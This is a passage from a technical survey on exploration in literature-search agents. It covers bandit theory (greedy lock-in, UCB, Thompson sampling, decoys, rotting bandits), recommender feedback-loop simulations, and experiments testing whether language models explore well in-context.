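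Only some choices need to be optimistic. If each choice is optimistic with probability q and the rest use any value in the range, the loss from learning which area is better rises by a factor of up to 1/q. With one optimistic choice in ten, the loss could be ten times as large, but it is mostly a one-time loss rather than one repeated on every search. The optimistic choices search the better area often enough to correct its record, which the other choices then follow. A team of agents could use this by making one member optimistic, provided they all read the same log. An exploration floor, which reserves a minimum share of searches for every area, works in a similar way.

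An agent's prior beliefs can keep it from ever searching an area. Suppose an agent expects area A to succeed 15% of the time and area B 10%, and always searches the area with the higher expected rate. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the agent has at least a 5% chance of never trying B, even if its beliefs are right on average. The 5% is the difference between the two expected rates.

The proof tracks the expected difference between A and B as the agent gathers evidence about A. Each result can raise or lower this difference, but its average across runs stays at 5 points. In runs where the agent tries B, the difference has fallen to zero or below by then, so the runs where it never tries B must contribute the whole 5-point average. Because the difference cannot exceed 100 points, these must be at least 5% of runs. If the agent's prior rules out success rates above 20% in any area, the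 same argument gives at least 25%. This matters for language models because they start with prior expectations about most research topics.

Many research agents work in short sessions, each with a fresh context and a memory file from earlier sessions. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies a similar arrangement with two options. Each session makes a few choices, sees the full history and explores only when this improves its own results. However long the sessions are, there is some chance that they collectively abandon the better option, and average regret grows in proportion to the number of sessions. The proof assumes that each choice carries a small penalty and that sessions may skip a turn. Without these assumptions, sessions judged only by their single best result keep learning, because after one success, trying either option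 cannot lower that result.

### Decoys

In the cases so far, an agent could learn about an area only by searching it. An agent that knows how areas are related might also learn about one area from results in another, which could make exploration unnecessary. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) works out exactly when this happens.

Suppose there are three areas, and the agent knows that one of the following maps gives their true success rates, but not which one. Map 1 is the correct one.

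| Map | Area A | Area B | Area C | Best area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 15% | 5% | 5% | A |
| 2 | 5% | 15% | 5% | B |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 15% | C |
| 4 | 2% | 5% | 2% | B |

A greedy agent picks the map that best fits its results and searches that map's best area. With only maps 1 to 3 on the list, it eventually finds area A however badly it starts. For example, if it keeps searching B, B's record approaches 5%, which rules out map 2. B is not the best area on either remaining map, so the agent leaves.

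Map 4 changes this. Suppose the agent searches each area once and fails in A and C, which happens with probability 0.85 × 0.95, or 81%. These failures fit map 4's rates for A and C better than those of maps 1 and 3. All three maps have the same rate for B, so no result from B can make map 1 or map 3 fit better than map 4. The best-fitting map is therefore always map 2 or map 4, and since B is the best area in both, the agent searches B forever.

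Map 4 is a decoy. It gives the correct success rate for the area it ranks best, but another area is actually better, and searching the top-ranked area never reveals the map's errors elsewhere. Slivkins and colleagues call a problem self-identifiable if knowing the exact success rate of any inferior area would be enough to show that it is inferior. A problem has this property exactly when it has no decoys. They prove that the greedy rule's loss per search shrinks to zero, whatever data it starts with, if and only if the problem is self-identifiable.

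The proof that greedy works without decoys generalises the case of maps 1 to 3. As the agent searches an inferior area, its record there approaches the true rate, and every map with the wrong rate for that area eventually fits worse than the true map. Without decoys, all the maps with the right rate place the best area elsewhere, so the agent leaves. The proof that greedy fails with a decoy relies on two events: early results in the other areas happen to resemble the decoy map, and results in the decoy's best area always stay close to their true rate. Both can happen together, and the agent then never leaves the decoy's best area. Slivkins and colleagues note that the probability of this could be quite low, although it is at least 81% in the three-area example.

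Most kinds of background knowledge allow decoys. An agent might know, for instance, that similar areas have similar success rates, which is plausible for research topics. One can still build a decoy from any inferior area with some successes by keeping its true rate and lowering the rates of all other areas as steeply as the similarity rule allows, so that this area becomes the best. Slivkins and colleagues conclude that the greedy rule fails in almost all problems of this kind. Knowing which papers resemble one another therefore doesn't remove the need to explore.

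### Two rules that keep exploring

Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules give every area a bonus for uncertainty. The best-known version, UCB1, works as follows:

1. Search every area once.
2. After t searches in total, give each area a score equal to its success rate so far plus √(2 ln t / n), where n is the number of searches in that area.
3. Search the area with the highest score, update its record and repeat from step 2.

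Suppose that after 1,000 searches, the good area has had 550 searches and each ordinary area 50, and each area's recorded rate matches its true rate. The good area's score is 0.15 + 0.16 = 0.31, and each ordinary area's is 0.05 + 0.53 = 0.58. The next search goes to an ordinary area, even though its recorded rate is a third of the good area's. Searching an area shrinks its bonus, while the bonuses of neglected areas slowly rise, so no area stays excluded.

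UCB1's bonus is large because it allows for payoffs that vary as much as a coin toss, whereas outcomes that succeed 5% of the time vary much less. A refinement called kl-UCB accounts for this. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ren and Zhang, 2024) traces it to Lai's work in 1987. kl-UCB scores each area by the highest success rate still plausible given its record. With the same records, the scores are about 24% for the good area and 34% for the ordinary ones. The next search still goes to an ordinary area, but the bonuses are much smaller.

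Thompson sampling uses random draws instead of a bonus. For each area, the agent draws a number from a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1, where s and f are the area's past successes and failures. This distribution represents the agent's uncertainty about the area's success rate. The agent searches the area with the highest number and updates that area's record. The chance of choosing an area therefore equals the agent's current probability that the area is the best.

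Thompson sampling is much less likely than the greedy rule to abandon an option after early failures. If the good area's first three searches all fail, the next draw for that area still exceeds 15% about half the time. After 20 straight failures, this happens 3% of the time. For two options whose success rates differ by Δ, *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) proves that regret grows no faster than a multiple of (ln T)/Δ + 1/Δ³. Ren and Zhang cite later proofs that Thompson sampling's regret approaches the lowest possible in the long run for many kinds of payoff, including successes and failures.

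### How much exploration is unavoidable

Lai and Robbins established this lowest possible regret in 1985. Their bound applies to rules that do well on every problem, meaning that regret always grows more slowly than any power of T. This excludes rules such as "always search area 4", which has no regret if area 4 happens to be the best. As Ren and Zhang state the result, any rule that achieves the bound must, in the long run, search an inferior area with success rate p at least

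ln T / kl(p, μ*)

times, where μ* is again the best area's rate. The quantity kl(p, q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easily data can distinguish a success rate of p from one of q:

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The formula limits the chance that an agent gives up on an area that looks worse than it is. If an area's true rate were just above 15%, the chance that n searches there would show a rate of about 5% is roughly e^(−n × kl(0.05, 0.15)). An agent that gave up on such an area would lose something on nearly every later search, so the chance of this mistake has to be around 1 in T to keep the expected loss small. Setting the expression equal to 1/T and solving for n gives the formula.

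For the ten-area example, kl(0.05, 0.15) is 0.0507 and the logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21, so each ordinary area gets about 180 of the 10,000 searches. The nine ordinary areas get about 1,630 in total, which leaves 84% for the good area. The effective number of areas falls from 10 to 2.2. An agent that uses the best possible rule therefore also narrows sharply, so a log with 84% of searches in one area is not evidence of a fault. With ten times the budget, each ordinary area gets only about 45 more searches, and the good area's share rises to 98%.

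The table compares several rules after 10,000 searches. The UCB figures are the shares at which all areas have equal scores, assuming each area's record matches its true rate. The urn figure assumes every area's weight grows at its average rate. The greedy figures are long-run averages.

| Rule | Good area's share of searches | Useful papers per 100 searches |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 10% | 6.0 |
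| Greedy, one initial search per area | Nearly all in 23–28% of runs, almost none in the rest | 7.3–7.8 |
| UCB1 | 41% | 9.1 |
| kl-UCB | 80% | 13.0 |
| Basic urn | 82% | 13.2 |
| Lai–Robbins visit counts | 84% | 13.4 |

The basic urn does well here because the good area is three times as good as the others, though its results vary more with early luck. Its disadvantage grows in longer runs. After a million searches, it has made about 9,400 outside the good area, compared with 2,500 under the Lai–Robbins formula. UCB1 never locks in, but it does poorly at this budget because its bonus is too large for rare successes.

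When areas are closer in quality, the formula requires many more visits to the weaker one. For success rates of 10% and 11%, kl(0.10, 0.11) is 0.000525, and the formula gives about 17,500 searches of the weaker area, which exceeds the whole budget of 10,000. The required number falls to half the total only when the budget reaches about 40,000 searches. An agent that has settled firmly on one of two such areas within 10,000 searches has gone beyond what its evidence supports, although, as in the urn model, choosing the weaker one lowers the agent's success rate only slightly.

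These visit counts are long-run results, and research agents rarely make enough searches for them to apply exactly. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, describe three phases. At first, the agent chooses almost evenly and regret grows in proportion to the number of choices. Then the agent begins to detect differences between the options, and regret grows logarithmically only in the last phase. They tested Thompson sampling on six options with success rates between 0.5% and 5%, a range that includes the 3% of Karpathy's coding run. Regret at first grew almost linearly, and it could reach the Lai–Robbins bound only on extremely long runs. They add that the bound holds only in the long run, and that some algorithms' regret stays well below it on any run short enough to test.

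The ten-area example has the same problem on short runs. For 1,000 searches, the formula gives 136 searches for each ordinary area, or 1,225 in total, which is more than the whole run. The figure of 180 at 10,000 searches is therefore a rough guide, not a minimum.

Upper bounds on regret can be just as uninformative. The bound that Ren and Zhang quote for UCB1 limits its regret after 10,000 searches to about 6,600 useful papers, but no agent in this example can lose more than 1,000. The bound is smaller than the largest possible loss only after about 80,000 searches. For runs of a few hundred or a few thousand searches, simulating the chosen rule with realistic success rates is more informative than citing its guarantee. If a language model makes the choices, these guarantees apply only if it follows one of the rules.

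### When greedy search is good enough

Researchers have found two situations in which the greedy rule performs well. In one, the agent's circumstances vary enough that it explores without trying to. Suppose each search answers a different user's question, and an area's success rate is a weighted sum of features of the question and the area, with the same weights for every area. If the questions are varied enough, the agent can learn all the weights from searches in any area, and so can estimate the success rates of areas it has never searched. Slivkins and colleagues show that the greedy rule eventually succeeds even if the variation is slight, as long as every feature varies.

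An agent that serves many users with unrelated questions has some of this variety, and much more than an agent that pursues a single goal for a week. Variety also doesn't help if an area's value depends on a feature that no other area shares. A new field with its own methods would be an example, since results in other fields give little evidence of whether those methods work. Slivkins and colleagues construct a decoy of this kind. Their positive result also relies on the weighted-sum formula. If the agent knows only that similar questions and areas have similar success rates, decoys are again the usual case.

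The greedy rule also does well when very many options are close to the best. Banihashem and colleagues cite results for cases with many more than √T options whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For 10,000 searches, that means well over 100 areas.

A larger version of the running example, with 20 good areas and 180 ordinary ones, shows why. After one search of each area, at least one good area has a success in 96% of runs, compared with 15% when there is only one good area. Some ordinary areas will also have started with a success, but their observed success rates fall towards 5% as the agent searches them. The agent then returns to a good area that started with a success, unless that area's rate has also fallen to about 5%.

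A literature could resemble this if the agent divides it into hundreds of narrow topics and many of them are about equally productive, but not if a few topics contain most of the useful papers. Even in the favourable case, the agent eventually concentrates on whichever good area started well and ignores most of the other 19. This does little harm if the aim is to collect as many useful papers as possible, but a lot if the aim is to survey a field.

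### Where literature search breaks the assumptions

The standard bandit problem assumes that each option has a fixed payoff rate and that the agent sees an accurate payoff immediately after each choice. All of these assumptions can fail in literature search.

Areas run out of useful papers. *Rotting Bandits* (Levine, Crammer and Mannor, 2017) introduced a version of the bandit problem in which an option's payoff falls as the agent uses it. Suppose the good area's success rate starts at 15% and drops by a tenth of a percentage point with each search, while the ordinary areas stay at 5%. The agent should leave after 100 searches, when the rates are equal, but the area's average over those searches is still 10%. An agent that relies on this average stays until about search 225, about 75 searches after the area's success rate reaches zero, and finds about five fewer useful papers than if it had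 left on time.

An area's recent results are a better guide in this situation. *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues, 2018) proposes an algorithm called FEWA that compares areas over increasingly long windows. It starts with each area's latest result, then uses the average of its last two, then its last three, and at each stage drops the areas that are clearly worse. When the window covers the whole record of one of the remaining areas, it stops and searches that one. In the worst case, regret grows roughly as √(KT), where K is the number of areas. This is the same rate as for areas that never run out, apart from a logarithmic factor.

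A greedy agent locked into an ordinary area will eventually exhaust it, which can also end the lock-in. If the agent judges areas by recent results, the exhausted area's average drops to zero and the agent tries the others again, including a good area it abandoned after one failure. If it uses the whole record, the early successes keep the average slightly above zero, so the agent keeps searching the empty area.

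When areas lose value only through use, an agent that knows their current success rates can take the best one each time, because an area it leaves alone will be just as good later. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) shows that this strategy can fall short when some areas also lose value with time. Suppose 15% of the agent's first 100 searches in area A find a useful paper and 5% of later ones do, regardless of when it makes them. Area B is a topical subject where 12% of searches succeed now, but none will after the agent's 100th search overall. Over 200 searches, always taking the higher rate means searching only A, which produces 20 useful papers. Searching B for the first 100 and A for the rest produces 27.

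New areas also keep appearing as the agent follows citations. Kim, Vojnović and Yun (2022), in *Rotting Infinitely Many-armed Bandits*, analyse an unlimited supply of options that decline with use. Their algorithm computes an upper confidence bound for the current option and discards the option once the bound falls below a threshold. If options decline fast enough for this to be the main source of loss, the worst-case loss per search grows with the cube root of the rate of decline, so it about doubles when areas run out eight times as fast. An agent with this rule narrows to one area at a time but keeps moving between areas during a run.

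Findings from different areas also overlap. Suppose areas A and B each contain 60 useful papers, with 30 in both. Once the agent has found everything in A, only 30 new papers remain in B, although it has never searched there. Models of exhaustion that treat areas separately would still give B a value of 60. An agent can reduce this error by counting a paper as a success only if it adds something new, but B's record will still be out of date until the agent searches B.

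It can take a long time to find out whether a search succeeded. If each verdict arrives 200 searches late and the agent updates its counts only then, a UCB rule will tend to choose the same area for most of that wait, because the area's average and search count don't change. Thompson sampling makes new random draws for each search, so it spreads its searches more while it waits. Neither rule can learn from a replication or citation that arrives years after the run has ended, so the agent has to rely on an immediate judgement, usually from a language model.

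That judgement may be biased, and bandit guarantees apply only to the success signal the agent records. If the judge misses nine in ten of the good area's useful papers and none elsewhere, the good area's recorded success rate is 1.5%, and the ordinary areas look best. By the Lai–Robbins formula, an efficient algorithm would give the good area about 520 of 10,000 searches, roughly half its share under an even spread. After 100,000 searches, its share would fall to 0.7%, and the problem would not show up in the agent's measured regret.

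## Simulated recommender systems and the narrowing they produce

Recommender systems choose the films, products or songs that a platform shows each person. They learn from what people click on or buy, but people mostly pick from what they are shown, and what they see may change what they like. This makes it doubtful that a success means the same thing throughout the run, as most bandit results assume it does. For a research agent, the items correspond to papers or areas, the recommender to the rule that divides up the searches, and a click to the judge's verdict that a paper is useful.

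Researchers usually study this loop by simulation. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) explain that platforms keep their data private and that studies of real users are short and rarely reproducible. Researchers can run a simulation for thousands of rounds, then repeat it with the same users and a different recommender. But the results depend on how they model users and measure narrowing, and both vary a good deal between studies. Simulation is less necessary for studying research agents, because an experimenter can repeatedly restart an agent from the same state.

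### Interests that grow with every click

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, represent a user's interest in each item as a number, positive for liking and negative for dislike, which changes as the user responds to recommendations. They track how far a user's interests have moved from where they began:

distance = √(sum over all items of (interest now − interest at the start)²).

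Interests are weakly degenerate if this distance eventually exceeds any given limit, even if it later shrinks again. They are strongly degenerate if, for any given limit, the distance eventually exceeds it and stays above it.

Two theorems describe what happens when the system shows the same item forever. Apart from a technical condition, weak degeneracy follows if there is some threshold above which interest always has a chance of rising and below which it always has a chance of falling. Strong degeneracy, in which interest goes to plus or minus infinity, has stricter requirements. Each change must be limited in size, and interest must rise on average by at least a fixed amount once it is high enough and fall on average by at least a fixed amount once it is low enough.

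Only strong degeneracy resembles lock-in, and the first theorem does not prove that lock-in occurs. A user whose interest always drifts back towards zero, with some random noise, can satisfy the theorem's conditions, because a long enough run of noise will eventually carry the interest past any limit.

The simulation has 100 items and one user, who sees five items at each of 5,000 steps. The user clicks on an item with probability 1/(1 + e^−m), where m is the user's current interest in it, so an interest of 1 gives a 73% chance of a click and an interest of −1 gives 27%. A click changes the interest by δ, and a showing without a click changes it by −δ. Each item has its own δ, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01. For an item with δ = 0.01 and an interest of 1, the average change per showing is 0.01 × (0.73 − 0.27), or 0.0046, and this average increases as the interest grows.

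If δ is negative, clicking lowers the interest, as when a listener tires of a song, and interest drifts back towards zero. Under Jiang and colleagues' own update rule, interest goes to infinity only for items with a positive δ, about half of the total, although they write that it does so for every item.

They compared five ways of choosing what to show. From fastest to slowest degeneration, these were:

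1. the "optimal oracle", which knows every δ and shows the items with the highest
2. the "oracle", which knows the user's current interests exactly and shows the five highest
3. Thompson sampling
4. a UCB rule
5. random choice

With every method except random choice, the system soon showed little besides the same five items, the narrowest range the set-up allowed. Random choice also changed the user's interests, but much more slowly.

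Large random errors in the oracle's knowledge slowed degeneration, but small ones sped it up. The exact oracle keeps showing the items the user liked most at the start, whereas a slightly noisy one occasionally shows something else and so finds items in which the user's interest grows faster. The same exploration would be useful in a literature search where each area has a fixed success rate, because it would lead the agent to the best area.

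The most effective remedy was a steady supply of new items combined with continued random exploration. If the pool is finite, the system must show at least one item infinitely often, and that item may degenerate. A pool that grows at least in proportion to time lets the system limit how often it shows each item. Jiang and colleagues tested this over 10,000 steps, starting with 100 items. Growth with the square root of time, to 600 items, stopped degeneration under random choice and was almost enough under UCB. Thompson sampling needed linear growth, to 50,100 items, and neither oracle stopped degenerating at any growth rate they tried.

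Linear growth in this test meant five new items per step, as many as the user saw. The published literature grows far more slowly than an agent can read it, but the part an agent knows about can grow as fast as it reads for a while, if the agent follows citations.

Tests on live platforms support keeping a large pool of items to recommend, though they measure user satisfaction and not changes in taste. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) reports that exploration enlarges the set of items a platform's users can discover. In a four-week experiment, a smaller set coincided with fewer satisfied daily users, and the loss grew over time. The pool can also grow with less exploration. In *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025), a platform became more selective about which users it showed unproven items to. It showed these items 20% less often, yet the pool of items it could recommend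 grew and users liked the explored items better.

### Do recommenders make people too much alike?

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates 100 users, each with a fixed utility for every item. Because their tastes never change, any harm comes from what the recommender learns and shows. The fixed utilities make this simulation closer to a literature in which every paper has a fixed worth.

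In each round, ten new items appear and every user picks one item they haven't had before. Users know, on average, 98% of an item's value to them in advance, but they pay less attention to items lower on the list. An item in position n keeps n^−0.8 of its appeal, so the tenth item must be more than six times as attractive as the first to be chosen over it.

Chaney and colleagues compared six recommenders. One ranks items by overall popularity. Content filtering matches item attributes to a user's past choices, social filtering uses the choices of the user's contacts, and matrix factorisation infers hidden tastes from patterns in everyone's choices. The other two, a random recommender and an "ideal" one that knows every user's true utilities, are benchmarks.

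The researchers either trained each system once, after 50 rounds of random recommendations, or retrained it every round after the first ten. Retraining closes the feedback loop, because the system learns from choices its own recommendations influenced.

To measure homogenisation, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the person the algorithm considered most similar. They computed the Jaccard overlap between the two users' choices, then subtracted the overlap the same pair would have had under the ideal recommender. The subtraction is meant to leave only excess similarity, since people with similar tastes should end up with similar items. After a single training, users became slightly too alike and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one kept pushing users' similarity further above that level.

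This extra similarity brought no matching gain in utility. Users who did worse than they would have under the ideal recommender also tended to be more homogenised. An algorithm that estimates a user's tastes poorly could produce both effects, so the correlation doesn't show that homogenisation caused the losses.

Chaney and colleagues also used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly consumption was spread over the items. The coefficient is the sum of the absolute differences in count between every ordered pair of items, divided by 2n²μ, where n is the number of items and μ is their mean count. It is zero when every item has the same count. In the ten-area example, it is 0.40 when one area gets half of the searches and the rest share the remainder equally, and 0.90 when one area gets everything. Matrix factorisation and content filtering made users about equally alike, but matrix factorisation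 concentrated consumption on fewer items, a difference that an operator would miss by measuring only how alike users were.

### One changed line reverses the result

Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, rebuilt this simulation and ran it 400 times. In an early version, they misread one detail and paired users by their true preferences instead of the algorithm's estimates, a difference of one line out of hundreds. Matrix factorisation and content filtering made users more alike than the ideal recommender did when pairs were based on the estimates, as in the original, but less alike when pairs were based on true preferences.

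In an invented example, Ana and Ben have nearly the same tastes, but the algorithm wrongly rates Ana and Cal as the most similar pair.

| Pair | Overlap under the ideal recommender | Overlap under the learned recommender | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben, truly alike | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| Ana and Cal, alike according to the algorithm | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.20 |

The algorithm gives Ana and Cal similar lists because it estimates that they are similar. The original measure includes only pairs that the algorithm rates as similar, so it selects the people whom the algorithm is most likely to make more alike. Measuring the truly similar pair leads to the opposite conclusion about the same recommendations.

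A coding error in the original study is an unlikely explanation. *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021), from the same research group, reports that the group's version gave qualitatively similar results to the original when it kept the original pairing. Both measures are reasonable. The original tests whether the algorithm pushes together people it rates as similar, while the alternative tests whether people with similar tastes end up with similar items. A score below the ideal on the alternative may just mean that the algorithm hasn't found the items they would both like.

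Some of the original evidence doesn't depend on this choice, because Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random. Every recommender except the random one still made these pairs more alike than the ideal recommender did. The popularity recommender had the largest effect and content filtering the smallest. The claim that retraining makes the population as a whole too uniform is therefore better supported than the claim about similar users.

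The comparison used to measure a research agent's breadth should be fixed before the run starts. If the agent revises the categories it uses to sort papers as it learns, its measured breadth may change even if its search does not.

### Narrowing when only beliefs change

*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) describes the simulated user who most resembles a searching agent. The user chooses 20 items, one at a time, from 200 arranged in a circle so that neighbours are similar. Each item has a fixed value that the user learns only by trying it. Because similar items tend to have similar values, each trial also changes the values the user expects neighbouring items to have.

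Suppose four items are arranged in a circle, each with an expected value of zero, and the correlation between neighbours is 0.5. The user tries item 0 and finds that it is worth 0.5. The expected value of its two neighbours rises to 0.25, and that of the opposite item rises to only 0.125, so the user tries a neighbour next. If item 0 had been worth −0.5, the neighbours would have a lower expected value than the opposite item, and a user who cares only about expected value would try the opposite item next.

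A cautious user might stay even then, because the trial has also reduced the uncertainty about the neighbours, from a variance of 1 to 0.75, compared with 0.94 for the item opposite. A user who dislikes uncertainty enough will prefer a neighbour that is probably poor to a distant item they know less about. An agent whose prompt asks for reliable results could behave the same way.

Without a recommender, users chose items closer and closer together. This narrowing happened only when similar items had correlated values, and it was stronger when the correlation was higher or the users were more cautious. Recommendations based on the part of each item's value that all users share reduced the narrowing by leading users beyond the parts of the circle they already knew. They also led users towards the same items, which made users more alike. Aridor and colleagues' results suggest that an agent that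 relies only on its own records will narrow its search, and that good outside information will broaden the search but make the agent more like others with the same information.

Their results also show why one can't judge the effect of narrowing by comparing successful runs with unsuccessful ones. Among users who cared only about expected value and had no recommender, those with the narrowest range did best on average. Users who found something good early stayed near it, while those who were disappointed kept moving, so early luck produced both the narrow range and the high value. Research agents' logs could show the same correlation even if every agent would have done better by looking further.

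### Broad searches that all look the same

A single measure of how varied all users' choices are can't separate how widely each user ranges from how much users differ from one another. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) measures the two separately. It places every item on a line by genre, then measures a user's breadth as the variance of the genre positions of the items that user consumed, and the difference between users as the variance of users' average genre positions.

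Suppose one agent searches at positions 1, 2 and 3 on such a line and another at 7, 8 and 9. Each agent's positions have a variance of 0.67, and the two averages, 2 and 8, have a variance of 9. If both agents later search at 2, 5 and 8, the variance within each agent rises to 6, but the variance between their averages falls to zero. Someone reading either agent's log alone would see a healthy broadening, even though the two agents together now cover three positions instead of six.

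Anwar and colleagues simulated 1,000 users for 100 rounds. Recommendations based on past consumption made users much more alike and pulled everyone towards mainstream genres. This broadened consumption for users with unusual tastes and narrowed it for those whose tastes were already mainstream, so the average user's breadth of consumption barely changed.

This differs from the finding of Aridor and colleagues that recommendation broadens what each user consumes, probably because the recommenders had different information. When Anwar and colleagues had their recommender reveal each item's true quality, users consumed a broader range of items and also became more alike. Counts of past consumption did not have this effect, because items in mainstream genres collect high counts whatever their quality. For a research agent, an expert's assessment of a paper may resemble information about true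 quality, and the paper's citation count may resemble a consumption count, although citations reflect quality to some extent.

The most recent simulations disagree about whether each user's range grows or shrinks. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) concluded that the feedback loop broadens individual purchases while concentrating overall demand on a few products. Four months later, largely the same team revised the conclusion about individual purchases. They ran eight recommenders on purchase records from Amazon and listening records from Last.fm, retraining them monthly for two simulated years. They varied the adoption rate, the share of choices that users make from the recommended list, from zero to 100%.

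At the end of the two years, users with higher adoption rates mostly had more even consumption, especially on Last.fm. But within each run, consumption became less even from month to month at every adoption rate. The earlier impression of growing diversity came from comparing end points. On Amazon, overall concentration also increased with adoption. With the SpectralCF recommender, the Gini coefficient over all items rose from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption.

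The decline over time appeared even at zero adoption, so the recommender can't be its only cause. The simulated users tend to repeat themselves, since 40% of the items they consider without a recommender are their own past favourites and another 40% are bestsellers. The measure may also contribute, because an individual's Gini coefficient is calculated over their whole history and covers only items they have already consumed. For someone who buys coffee 80% of the time and tea 20% of the time, the coefficient is zero after one purchase and 0.30 in the long run, although their habits never change.

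For the same reason, an agent that divides its searches equally between two areas would score zero, the most diverse result possible, no matter how many other areas it had abandoned. Barlacchi and colleagues point out a related case on Last.fm, where SpectralCF made each user's listening more even without leading users to new artists. Calculating shares over a fixed list of areas avoids this problem because abandoned areas stay in the calculation.

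The similarity between users also depended on the data. On Amazon, three recommenders more than doubled it as adoption went from zero to full. On Last.fm, which had many more items per user, it rose by at most 15%. Copies of one research agent may be closer to the Amazon case the smaller the field they search. But they also share a language model, a source of similarity that the simulated users don't have.

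### What could play the part of taste

A person who comes to like a kind of music through hearing it gets more from it afterwards, but a paper doesn't become more accurate because an agent has read others like it. If interest never changes, the distance that Jiang and colleagues measure stays at zero, and their theorems are uninformative. An agent could still lock in by abandoning areas too early, but bandit theory already covers that.

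Some exceptions are legitimate. Reading in an area teaches an agent the area's terms and methods, so a paper may be more useful to the agent when read tenth than when read first, even though its value to the field is the same.

It would be more worrying if only the judge's assessment of papers changed. An agent acts on that assessment, and at least three parts of a typical design could make it more favourable to areas the agent has already searched.

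The first is the context, the text in the language model's input when it decides. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked six models for their positions on political statements, had them read long texts on political topics, and asked again. Depending on the model, between 7% and 27% of the stated positions changed. When the models did their own web research instead, 2% to 11% changed, but the actions they chose in related tasks changed in 8% to 25% of cases. An agent's reading can therefore alter its later choices even when its stated opinions change little. But these were political questions, and the experiment didn't test whether a model that has read many papers in an area rates the next one more highly.

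A written memory could have a similar effect and would outlast the context. Lucherini and colleagues simulated a comparable process by adding content creators to the recommender loop. Each creator starts by producing items of many kinds, then shifts towards the kinds that users picked. On average, creators narrowed under every recommender, including the random one, and they narrowed faster under those based on popularity or social contacts. An agent that writes new hypotheses from notes on its earlier successes is much like these creators. Its ideas could narrow even if something else chose at random which of them to test.

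The judge may also share the agent's expectations. *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (Noordeh, Levin and colleagues, 2020) simulates viewers who watch every film the system recommends and give it exactly the rating the system predicted. Over ten rounds, the average distance between recommended films fell from 6.75 to 6.30, a decline that is far outside the random variation but only 7%. The assumed behavior is unrealistic for people, but less so for an agent in which one language model predicts which papers will be useful, retrieves them and then judges whether they were.

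A drifting judge could stop an agent from correcting its overestimates. Suppose the judge accepts 5% of searches in an ordinary area at first, and each acceptance raises this rate by half a percentage point. After 20 acceptances, which take about 230 searches, the rate is 15%, the same as in the good area. Further searching makes the overestimate worse. A UCB rule would still revisit the good area occasionally, but each visit would seem to confirm that the ordinary area is at least as good.

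It is unknown whether real judges drift like this. The theorem of Jiang and colleagues gives strong degeneracy only when there is a push that doesn't fade as interest grows. Reading the agent's list of past successes before every verdict might give a judge such a push, but there is no obvious source of one if the judge sees each paper in a fresh context, with no notes from earlier in the run.

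## Tests of how language models explore

In many research agents, a language model, rather than a fixed rule, reads the record of past searches and chooses where to search next. The model might keep returning to neglected areas, as a UCB rule does, or abandon areas early, as the greedy rule can. Researchers test which it does by giving models small search problems whose best answers they already know.

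### Suffix failures

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris et al., 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a bandit problem with five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and the other four 40%. In each round, the model received a description of the problem and the history of its choices and rewards, then picked a button.

Payouts over 100 rounds are too noisy to separate good strategies from bad ones, so the researchers counted suffix failures instead. A run has a suffix failure if the agent never chooses the best option after a given round, usually the halfway point.

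With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 had suffix failures in five of ten runs. The greedy rule had them in 48% of runs, UCB in 2% and Thompson sampling in 1%. In 20 longer runs of 500 rounds, GPT-4 abandoned the best button more than 60% of the time. The problem would not have been visible from payouts alone, since GPT-4's median payout over 100 rounds was higher than UCB's.

GPT-4 chose the button with the best record only 52% of the time, so it was not simply greedy, but it tended to stay with one button for several rounds. When the prompt asked for a probability for each button instead of a single choice, GPT-4 made the opposite mistake and kept spreading its choices almost evenly. The only combination of model and prompt that worked was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a summary from a separate program of each button's average payout and number of presses.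 In 40 runs of 200 rounds, this version had suffix failures in 3% of runs, compared with 12% when it saw the raw history instead of the summary.

In short runs, an agent can have a suffix failure without having given up on the best area. An agent that gives that area 1% of its searches will miss it for 50 searches in a row about 60% of the time. An agent that chooses at random will almost never have a suffix failure, even though it learns nothing.

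### Newer models

GPT-4 struggled partly because it misread the record of past results. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, showed models complete histories for five options and asked only which had the best average so far. GPT-4 did poorly, especially with long histories and close averages, while GPT-5-mini was right every time. But the greedy rule also chooses the option with the best average, so a model that reads its record perfectly may still not explore.

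*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on whole searches, including one through a branching tree with hidden rewards. Some branches were traps whose rewards started high and then barely improved, while rewards on other branches started low and rose steadily. With 48 queries, GPT-5 reached 63% of the highest possible reward on average. A program a few lines long that picks nodes at random, favouring those next to high rewards, reached 96%.

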